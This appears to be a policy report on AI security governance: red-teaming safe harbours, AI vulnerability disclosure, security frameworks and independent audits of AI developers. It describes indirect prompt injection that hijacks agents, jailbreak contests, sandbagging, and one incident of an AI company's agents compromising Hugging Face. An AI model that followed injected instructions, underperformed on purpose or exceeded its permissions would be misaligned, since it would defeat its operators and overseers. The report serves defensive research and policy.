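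Researchers need legal protection because testing a model for harm often means breaking its terms of service. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked companies for two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not take legal action against good-faith, public-interest researchers who follow established disclosure practices. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not close their accounts. Researchers need this second protection because an automated filter cannot distinguish their 500 requests for malware from an attacker's. Under the proposal, companies would also not be the sole judges of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. Offering a legal safe harbour has since become fairly common advice. CPO Magazine reports that disclosure guidelines from July 2026 recommend assuring good-faith researchers that they will not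 face hacking charges.

A bug bounty pays people for reporting flaws. OpenAI's programme, which excluded jailbreaks, opened in 2023 with rewards of $200 to $20,000, and the company raised the maximum to $100,000 in 2025. Google's AI bounty, launched in October 2025, pays up to $30,000. It also excludes jailbreaks but covers attacks such as an injected instruction that unlocks someone's front door. Google said at the launch that it had already paid more than $430,000 for AI-related bugs. GitLab also learned of its prompt injection flaw through a bounty.

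When companies do pay for jailbreaks, they tend to run separate contests with a narrow target. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to break a prototype safeguard against chemical weapons questions. Over about a week, 339 people held more than 300,000 chats. Four passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. A contest like this tests one safeguard well, but it doesn't reward someone who finds a jailbreak in a different model a month later.

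A published report can show attackers how to exploit a flaw. An embargo solves this when a patch is coming, but prompt injection and jailbreaks may never be completely fixed. Developers could share the details among themselves and publish only the type of flaw and the date. Anthropic does something similar for software bugs by publishing a hash of each report, a digital fingerprint that doesn't reveal the contents. When the details are published, anyone can check that they match the hash. The same method should work for jailbreaks, but some details might have to stay secret permanently, and outsiders would then have to trust claims about how severe those flaws are.

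A safe harbour could also attract criminals posing as researchers. It would protect only people who follow the disclosure rules, so anyone who exploits what they find, or never reports it, would have no protection in court. That doesn't help the company decide at the time whether to close the account. Vetting researchers in advance, for example through a university, would help, but it would exclude hobbyists, who find a good share of jailbreaks.

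A programme open to every kind of flaw will receive thousands of screenshots of silly chatbot answers, and somebody has to read them. A strict form and a hub that merges duplicates would reduce the number of reports to read, as Longpre and colleagues intend, but this solution is weaker now than it was in 2025 because AI can fill in the form.

### When AI models find the bugs

In February 2026, Anthropic told Axios that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 serious, previously unknown flaws in open-source libraries (*Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*, 2026). Two months later, it judged a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous to release. Instead, it started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to the model so that they can repair their software before attackers have a similar one. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft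 and the Linux Foundation (Anthropic, 2026). The project had about 50 partners at first, and in June Anthropic announced roughly 150 more, many of them in power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

In the first month or so, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser. These companies used their own staff to repair their own code.

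Open-source software is different because volunteers maintain much of it. Anthropic itself scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) sent the early totals to a security mailing list in May, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November totals.

| Open-source flaws found with Claude models | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
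|---|---|---|
| Candidates, before any checking | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects receiving reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates, maintainers received about 150 reports a week and patched about 23. The share of reported flaws that were patched doubled from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a known patch tripled from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Anthropic says it probably misses some patches because maintainers often fix flaws without announcing it. It also says serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly.

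The quality of the reports is harder to establish. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of the candidates by November and confirmed 94.2 percent as real, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that "real" includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers will not fix. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without that outside check, sometimes at the maintainers' request.

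VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is the most detailed criticism, though VulnCheck sells vulnerability data. Its best evidence comes from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning service for maintainers, curl rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess nine. Curl therefore rejected about three-quarters of the reports it assessed, which is far from 94.2 percent being right. Curl is one project with demanding maintainers, so the figure may not apply to other projects, but maintainers' judgments matter because they have to handle the reports.

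Some of VulnCheck's other numbers are less damning than they look. Its count of 217 fixes, which Poireault (2026) repeated in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, includes only bugs marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger omits most details until an embargo ends, which probably explains why Anthropic's total is higher, at 629. VulnCheck also reads a jump in duplicates, from two to more than 1,600, as a sign that other people are finding the same bugs first, but Anthropic defines a "duplicate" in the ledger as a bug that Anthropic itself recorded twice.

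VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the 93,450 CVE numbers published in 2026, and knows of attackers using only two of them. Perhaps most of these bugs were never much use to attackers, or perhaps the patches arrived in time. Speakers at the CVE Program's July forum (2026) made the general point that more published vulnerabilities need not mean more risk, since attackers use a small fraction of them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained in June that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic would not release the details. Anthropic has revealed more since, as embargoes have ended, but the complaint about patching is still largely justified.

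Slow patching is a bigger problem when attackers also have AI. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that agents can turn public clues about a vulnerability into a working attack, which makes embargoes less effective. A 90-day embargo is reasonable if nobody else is likely to find the bug in that time. Once many people have a model that can find it, keeping the bug secret protects users less, because an attacker could discover it independently before it is patched.

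Companies with paid staff can speed up their patching. Microsoft fixed 55 flaws in its regular February release (Bicer, 2026, *Patch Tuesday February 2026*) and a record 570 in July, according to The CyberWire. February's count was unusually low, so the tenfold rise exaggerates the trend. Several schemes now try to send volunteers fewer and better reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked, private reports for six projects. Anthropic's scanner includes a proposed fix with each report, according to Gooding (2026) in *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings*. AI-written fixes can be good. At the July forum, Chris Nims of the bank Capital One said that about 80 percent of the fixes he discussed needed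 no changes, though people still reviewed them.

The CVE Program's six-month *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* lets leading AI companies assign CVE numbers to bugs they find in other people's software. A human has to validate each finding, and the company should propose a fix where feasible. If the supplier has no numbering authority of its own, the AI company must offer it a choice of authority and wait 72 hours. The pilot does not change how the programme treats flaws in the AI companies' own models.

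### The US clearinghouse

In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, which also covers government testing of AI models, President Trump told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities within 30 days. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gives the clearinghouse the jobs of coordinating scanning to avoid duplicated work, finding and validating vulnerabilities, and coordinating patching. Participation is voluntary. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it was already taking in and prioritising vulnerabilities.

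Reports enter through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University that the US cybersecurity agency CISA uses for disclosure. Software removes duplicates and ranks the reports before analysts see them. GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* reports that, according to CISA, Gold Eagle supplements private and community efforts and does not replace them.

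Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) collected experts' views a month after the clearinghouse launched. Katie Moussouris, who runs the disclosure consultancy Luta Security, saw "real value" in a body that checks findings, merges duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts, and warned that a single store of unpatched vulnerabilities would be a "juicy target". Alex Stamos, of the security company Corridor, saw no need for the government to step in and would rather rebuild CISA. Dan Lorenc, of the software security company Chainguard, expected most finders to keep going to vendors first, and thought the government would be most useful in telling people which action to take.

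Companies also have a legal reason to hesitate to share vulnerabilities. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a lawyer's warning that sharing vulnerabilities could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. A 2015 law gives some protection for sharing information about cyber threats, but a law firm's September briefing, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), noted that the law would expire at the end of that month unless Congress renewed it.

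Moussouris urged the Treasury to record a baseline, warning that otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". The open-source figures are a guide to what to measure. Removing duplicates and false alarms would save maintainers time, but somebody still has to write, test and release patches for 4,460 reported flaws, and the order provides no maintainers. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, objects that the order sets no disclosure pathway for what AI models find and leaves the large volume of reports to programmes built for human researchers.

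Gold Eagle resembles the hub that Longpre and colleagues wanted, but the order covers software vulnerabilities, while they were writing about flaws in AI systems. The bug in Amazon's agent tools would be covered, but the jailbreak that works on four companies' models probably would not, so its finder would still have to write to each company separately.

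## How cybersecurity frameworks take in new AI threats

A security team can find plenty of official advice on the refund agent, mostly in catalogues called frameworks. Some frameworks list threats, such as instructions hidden in an email. Others list controls (protective measures, such as a cap on refunds) or outcomes, such as "only authorised people and programs can move money".

Most AI frameworks describe what a system should achieve but don't include a test method, meaning a procedure that ends in a result. A similar framework for kettles might state that the handle should not burn anyone, but not how to measure its temperature. Two companies can therefore follow the same AI framework and still not know whose system is easier to attack.

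### How prompt injection entered the frameworks

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, February 2023) introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection. Until then, researchers had generally assumed that anyone attacking a language model was typing into it. The paper showed that invisible text on a web page could influence Microsoft's Bing Chat. It also discussed assistants that read emails, look up personal data and send replies, which is most of what the refund agent does. An injected email might make such an assistant forward the injection to other people, like a computer worm.

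Threat catalogues covered new AI threats within a year. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of web security risks, came first with a list of the ten main risks for language model applications. MITRE's ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy followed. Controls seem to have taken longer. Australia's Information Security Manual, a government catalogue of controls, covered prompt injection before its December 2025 edition, according to IDM's *From Securing AI to using AI for Cyber Defence*.

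| Date | Step | Months since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Greshake and colleagues describe the attack | 0 |
| August 2023 | OWASP ranks prompt injection first in its list | 6 |
| October 2023 | MITRE adds prompt injection to ATLAS | 8 |
| January 2024 | NIST includes indirect prompt injection in its first finished taxonomy | 11 |
| January 2025 | CAISI publishes hijacking tests without a pass mark | 23 |
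| Before December 2025 | Australia's manual includes a control for prompt injection | Under 34 |
| November 2026 | NIST drafts a taxonomy with a separate index of attacks on agents | 45 |
| Still to come | An agreed pass-or-fail test | More than 45 |

NIST was able to respond quickly partly by luck, because its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning was still in draft when the paper on indirect prompt injection appeared. The original draft, Tabassi, Burns and colleagues' *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, dates from 2019. NIST replaced it with a new draft in March 2023, a month after the prompt injection paper, and published the first finished edition in January 2024, more than four years after the original draft.

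Adding a threat to a catalogue takes little more than a convincing demonstration, but creating a test also requires people to agree on the details of the attack and how much failure to accept. In a May presentation, NIST (2026) described CAISI as still developing its hijacking evaluations, with more realistic settings and automated attackers. In October, Salbego (2026) proposed another method in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, based on a study of 14 models.

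In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand published joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. They warn that the results of agent evaluations may change with small differences in wording, vary between scenarios and only partly reflect real use. In their view, these limits make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably.

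Even an agreed pass mark might not last. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) sets out the NIST proof, which uses the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem, and concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any set of guardrails. For any program that checks proofs and any large enough number n, the checker can never confirm that a particular harmful prompt can be printed only by programs longer than n. If it could, a program shorter than n could search all possible proofs, find such a prompt and print it, which would contradict the proof.

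The theorem seems too weak to support this conclusion. The checker can't establish how short a program could produce the prompt, but a filter can block a harmful prompt without knowing that. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack, though it would be useless. The practical argument in the same paper is better. Modern models accept prompts so long that nobody could test them all, so Vassilev recommends constantly searching for new attacks and updating the defences. A shop that took this advice would have to keep testing its agent after the first pass.

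### What the main documents do

NIST's taxonomy provides a shared vocabulary for attacks on AI systems. For predictive systems, such as image classifiers, it lists evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and for generative systems it adds misuse. The 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues is still the finished version. Its index gives each kind of attack an identifier (misuse is NISTAML.018), so other documents can refer to the same kind of attack without ambiguity.

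On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102 (NIST, 2026), which focuses on attacks on agents and has a second index for them. The draft mostly uses "SI", for super intelligence, where earlier editions used "AI". The comment period closes on 18 December. Vassilev and colleagues intend the taxonomy to inform other standards and practice guides, so it would be unfair to fault it for lacking a test.

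ATLAS and the OWASP lists are more useful for planning an attack exercise. ATLAS, which MITRE keeps updating, groups techniques by the attacker's goal, so a red team can build a realistic sequence from it. Each OWASP list covers ten risks, which makes it easier to use but less complete. The six agencies recommend both for working out what might go wrong, but warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list focus on language models and may miss attacks specific to agents. OWASP's newer *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026* should fill some of that gap.

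NIST's *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It follows the framework's existing list of outcomes that an organisation should achieve, such as defining, enforcing and reviewing access permissions. The Profile covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI.

NIST published the preliminary draft of its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) on 16 December 2025. More than 6,500 people had contributed, though SiliconANGLE (2025) reported a mixed first reaction from security professionals. NIST was still holding working sessions on the Profile in May 2026. It plans to release a full public draft and hold a third workshop before the final version, according to the roadmap in its *Cyber AI Profile Workshop* (2026).

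NIST has a large general catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53. A control overlay selects and adapts the controls that suit a particular kind of system. In January 2026, NIST was working on overlays for agents, language models and predictive systems.

For the malicious email, the taxonomy names the attack, and ATLAS helps a red team imitate it. The Profile would point the shop to outcomes such as enforced permissions, and an overlay would suggest specific controls. The shop would still have to decide how many malicious emails to send in a test.

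ETSI EN 304 223 is the closest of these documents to a standard in the ordinary sense, because it states requirements. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute developed it from a voluntary British code of practice and has published it as a European standard. It sets baseline requirements for AI models and systems, including security testing before release, but a weak test can meet the testing requirement.

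CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies, are writing a separate cybersecurity standard for the EU's AI Act. The Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to withstand attempts to alter their use or performance. It lists poisoned data, poisoned models, inputs designed to cause mistakes, and attacks on confidentiality. It does not name prompt injection, which arguably counts as one of those inputs. The standard has to turn these general duties into requirements a company can show it meets, and it would carry legal weight if the EU adopted it. The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so the shop would not have to follow the standard.

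The European Commission presented its *EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* on 7 July 2026. The Commission plans to improve Europe's ability to evaluate models before they reach the market, and to set up a secure platform where organisations in sectors such as energy, health and finance can test AI. It will also work with the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, on secure access to advanced AI for cybersecurity. The platform could eventually produce test methods that others reuse, but the announcement doesn't include any.

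### The refund agent under two of these documents

The six agencies' guidance might rule out the shop's agent from the start. It says organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and reading customer records and paying out money arguably do not qualify. In one of its scenarios, which closely resembles the shop's, a company connects an outside scheduling tool to its customer support agent, and an attacker takes over the tool. The agent keeps relying on permissions it checked only at start-up, and the attacker moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

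If the shop went ahead anyway, it would give the agent its own identity and the narrowest permissions that still let it work. The software would check those permissions again for every refund. Filters would scan incoming emails for injected instructions, and the shop would keep the logs where the agent could not write to them. A person would approve high-impact actions, and the shop, not the agent, would decide what counted as high-impact. Before launch, the shop would attack the agent in a sandbox. It would then give the agent more freedom in stages, with a way to reverse each one.

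Australia's Information Security Manual covers much of the same material in numbered controls. IDM reports that the December 2025 edition added controls on fine-grained permissions, rate limits, output filtering and performance monitoring. In March 2026, the manual made boards or executive committees responsible for keeping AI secure and under human supervision. It also barred the use of an organisation's data to train AI models without the data owners' informed and explicit consent.

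The June 2026 edition goes further in using AI for security, calling for "suitable" AI models to help detect security events, carry out penetration tests and test software. Its rules for software developers now apply to AI as well as people, so a coding agent that wrote the shop's refund checks would need enough security skill for the job. When someone removes a chat session, the organisation must also securely delete the session's prompts and outputs.

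That last control could conflict with the agencies' advice to keep comprehensive logs. The shop would want to keep the malicious email and the agent's response as evidence of fraud, and IDM notes that deletion must be consistent with legal and record-keeping duties.

| Task | Six-agency guidance | Australia's manual | What neither tells the shop to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading emails | Filter inputs for injected instructions | Mitigate prompt injection | The share of malicious emails that get through |
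| Paying refunds | Check permissions each time, and have a person approve high-impact actions | Use fine-grained permissions and rate limits | The expected loss to fraud per month |
| Testing the agent | Attack it in a sandbox, and repeat attempts | Use suitable AI in penetration tests | Success rate for a stated attacker and number of attempts |
| Keeping records | Log actions, and keep the agent from altering the logs | Delete prompts and outputs with the session | The share of attacks that the records would reveal |

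Some of these gaps are reasonable. A bank and a lamp shop should have different limits on refunds, and a government agency writing a manual cannot know how much either can afford to lose. But the guidance also gives the shop no method for working out its own limit. A single $40 refund would hardly count as high-impact, while a thousand in one night would, and the shop has to recognize that difference on its own.

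The testing advice is vague in ways that could change the results. The agencies suggest sampling several responses to the same prompt, which would help reveal attacks that work only occasionally, but they don't say how many. The Australian manual's advice depends nearly entirely on how testers interpret the word "suitable". Tests by Kurakin and colleagues showed that results depend heavily on the attacking model, so two testers could run the same penetration test with different AI models and reach opposite conclusions about the same agent.

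### Extending old frameworks or writing new ones

In January 2026, NIST asked the public how to secure AI agents and whether its existing frameworks needed extensions for them. *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) summarises more than 80 substantive replies. The most common position was that NIST should add to its current frameworks rather than build a parallel one. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations took this view. Companies that have already paid to follow the current frameworks have a reason to prefer this, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology agreed with them.

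The six agencies also agree that organisations should handle AI security within the frameworks they already use, because AI systems are still software and hardware on a network and face many familiar threats. The refund agent example mostly supports this argument. Narrow permissions, separate approval for large payments and protected logs are all much older than language models, and together they would limit how much an attacker could steal with a malicious email. Security chiefs had also told NIST that they were already busy and did not want it to duplicate existing work.

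The argument for new frameworks is that agents break some assumptions behind the old ones. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told NIST it was worried about failures spreading between connected systems and about a lack of accountability (FDD, 2026). The six agencies accept part of this argument, saying that rules designed for people do not always work for agents and that examining each component separately is not enough. They recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, which also looks for dangerous interactions between components. Cheah (2026), in *Understand How AI Systems Can Be Attacked, and Defend Them*, urges security teams to explore emerging AI-specific frameworks.

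The definition of an incident is the clearest example of a poor fit. Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing definitions do not suit an authorised agent that causes harm. Suppose the refund agent misreads the shop's policy and pays a thousand undeserved refunds overnight. Nobody has broken in, and the agent has used only the permissions the shop gave it. Many respondents also wanted agents to have their own verifiable credentials, and treated NIST's current identity guidelines as a foundation that does not yet cover agents properly.

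So far, NIST has dealt with these problems by extending its existing guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports on a May meeting of more than 400 people and lists updating the agency's incident response guidelines among the next tasks. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which covers AI training and test environments, defines a new kind of incident but ties its advice to the existing Cybersecurity Framework. This is probably the better approach, because NIST can widen a definition without rewriting everything around it, and the history of the taxonomy suggests that a new framework would take years.

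Neither extending an existing framework nor writing a new one would supply the missing measurements, which both approaches need. Google asked NIST for benchmarks designed for agents, and researchers at Princeton asked for agreed ways to evaluate reliability. The Princeton group argued that critical infrastructure needs systems that work 99.9 to 99.999 percent of the time, which today's agents do not reach.

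The gap matters more once people outside the security team rely on a framework. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect that a voluntary NIST standard would become a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and that government buyers and insurers would adopt it too. They also warn that if NIST chose one company's design for agent identity, competitors would have to build around it. Following a framework might then get the shop cheaper insurance, even though the insurer still wouldn't know how often the agent pays a thief.

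## Independent audits of AI developers

The online shop rents the model behind its refund agent, so it relies on developer claims it cannot check. The developer might say that it attacked the model for a month and released it only after the security team agreed. An outside laboratory could also attack the model and report how often its attacks succeeded, but it would not learn from them whether the month of testing took place, whether the developer published only its best results, or whether a manager overruled the security team. To find out, an auditor would read the logs and interview the team. The auditor would also check that the shop is getting the model the developer tested.

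METR, a Californian nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, did something like this for a claim by Anthropic. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued, mainly from a survey of 16 staff, that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating AI research was low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some of the material its reviewers used: five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but later evidence persuaded it to agree. The weakness was in the company's argument, so a benchmark score would not have exposed it.

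Auditors of AI developers have no generally accepted requirements to apply. They can still check a company against its own policies and public claims, but a developer that promises very little can easily pass such an audit.

### A plan for auditing whole companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest proposal. Its 48 authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all assess AI companies, so some of them stand to gain from demand for audits. They want independent auditors with deep access to non-public information to verify developers' safety and security claims, and to evaluate their systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. The proposal applies to developers that keep their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model)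 to themselves. It doesn't cover a business that only uses a model, like the shop.

The audits would cover four kinds of risk:

- deliberate misuse, such as fraud or cyberattacks
- unintended behaviour, such as an agent deleting important files
- failures of information security, including theft of the model
- harm that develops between people and AI systems, such as emotional dependence

Brundage and colleagues checked this list against 300 recent incidents. It covered all except those that did not involve frontier AI or did little harm. Brundage and colleagues leave out slower changes to society, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI.

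The proposed audits would cover the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. The developer's public chatbot might be well protected while its staff use a stronger model with wider permissions. An engineer might loosen a filter the day after the audit. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the filters that the auditors tested. The auditors would therefore examine computing hardware and decision-making as well as models. For example, records of computing use might reveal a large training run that nobody had mentioned.

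Audits would vary in depth. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an auditor's conclusion. The costs are their own rough estimates.

| Level | What auditors can see | Time and cost | What they can detect | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs from several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months, $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and glaring gaps in documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment |
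| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, decision records, and staff in several departments | Months, $1 million or more | Negligence and cherry-picked results | Problems outside the samples, and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | All models, processes and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Several years, several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or the hardware |
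| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records of all computing, plus unannounced inspections by several teams | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

Auditors at the two lower levels look for mistakes and assume the company is not actively deceiving them, while auditors at the two higher levels also look for fraud. AAL-4 draws on arms control and might one day let the United States and China verify an agreement on AI safety.

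Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The most advanced might be defined as companies that, within the past year, produced a system less than three months behind the best. In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, with heavy investment.

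Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, METR asked for more evidence in writing and in conversation, and both revised their documents during the review. Brundage and colleagues admit that work at this level would not qualify as an audit under some other industries' standards. A shop that reads "independently audited" on a developer's website should therefore ask which AAL the audit met.

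The plan has four conditions for success, each with suggested next steps:

- **Audits have to stay rigorous.** Funders should pay for independent checks of audits, and policymakers should create a body that can discipline auditors.
- **There have to be enough auditors.** An accreditation programme and legal protection for good-faith work would help.
- **Developers need reasons to take part.** Governments could require audits of the AI they buy, and settle whether insurers may exclude AI risks.
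- **The two highest levels need better technology.** Companies, governments and philanthropists should pay for research, and the leading developers should try out early versions.

### What evaluators can see

Each of these levels depends on how much the developer lets an outsider see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between access to the model, information about it, and time to evaluate it. Outside evaluators often get little of any of these. They can usually send the model questions and read its answers, sometimes with its written reasoning, but they cannot examine its internal workings. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

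When a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, an evaluator learns little about what it could do, so the evaluator needs a version without the training or filters that cause refusals. If that version does badly, it may lack the ability or may be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The model's written reasoning and its activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works, could help the evaluator tell these apart. Access to the probabilities the model assigns to each word gives steadier estimates than sampling answers one at a time. An evaluator who knows what the model trained on can also judge whether it had already seen the test.

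The timing of an audit matters as much as its depth. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has supported outside tests of early versions before release, but many evaluators have seen only the final version. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing just before release could not have caught problems like the compromise of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had a stake in this argument because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is hard to dispute, since an outsider who arrives just before release cannot prevent an incident that happened months earlier.

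The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it in practical terms. According to the code, this may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these phrases to three access levels:

| Access level | Model and information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Questions and answers only, with minimal information | A minor update or a low-risk model |
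| AL2, "state of the art" | Some internals, with substantial information | A significant jump in ability |
| AL3, "more innovative" | All internals, with comprehensive information | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

This matching is their interpretation, and the code's standards may change. The AL scale describes what an evaluator can see, while the AAL scale describes how far to trust an audit. Despite their similar names, the two scales don't line up. Word probabilities are part of AAL-1, the lowest level of audit, but Charnock and colleagues treat them as partial access to internals, which belongs in AL2. A developer and an auditor could therefore agree to "level 1" and expect different things.

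Developers have reasons to be careful about what access they give evaluators. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design. An evaluator who studies the filters learns how to get past them, and a malicious one could use an unfiltered model for an attack. Evaluators who work for several companies might also accidentally carry knowledge from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think safeguards from other industries would mostly deal with them. Setting up those safeguards still takes staff time, and companies may lack people with the right experience.

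### Weighing one kind of access against one risk

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) offer a way to think through these risks in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. Their report for RUSI, a British defence think tank, had Google's support and drew on 39 experts. It includes a grid of kinds of access and security risks, with most combinations rated low, medium or high risk.

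An auditor who suspects a model of sandbagging may want to read its activations, which requires read access to the model's internals. In the table, this access has a high rating for model theft, meaning that it is the main way to carry out the theft, which would be much harder without it. Someone who can read all the weights can copy them, and the developer cannot recall a copy. Access to questions and answers has only a medium rating for theft, because the thief would have to train an imitation from the answers.

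Something similar has already happened by accident. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

To reduce the risk of theft, Hurel and colleagues propose that the developer block exports and keep the weights in a secure enclave, hardware that isolates data even while a program is using it. The developer and auditor would together limit access to what the evaluation needs, record and review each session, and screen the staff. Their contract would protect the developer's intellectual property and require the auditor to destroy data afterwards.

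With these controls, the auditor could run an approved program alongside the weights and take away only the measurements. That would probably be enough to investigate sandbagging, and nobody outside the company would hold a copy of the model. The method is still immature. Anthropic and UK AISI used secure enclaves in a trial described by Brundage and colleagues, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Other risks would remain. Accidental exposure is rated high in the same row, partly because someone might store the weights in a badly configured cloud account.

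The ratings are expert judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. The grid does not estimate how often thefts happen or how far the controls would lower a rating. A developer can use it to choose protections, but not to calculate whether a particular audit is worth the risk.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like" access. The six METR staff have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic has no veto over their conclusions. However, it can require narrow redactions,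 and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

Redactions can remove a great deal even when the company has no veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose this because it had kept the right to say when Anthropic redacted something and whether the findings depended on it. The assessment includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's description of it.

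Even so, outsiders learned something from the assessment that they could not have learned from a test. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was accurate but misleading, and only someone who had read both versions could have pointed that out.

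The amount of redaction varies. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and had been given access to the companies' most capable internal models. The companies approved what METR could disclose. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any redactions that mattered to its conclusions are explicitly noted in the report.

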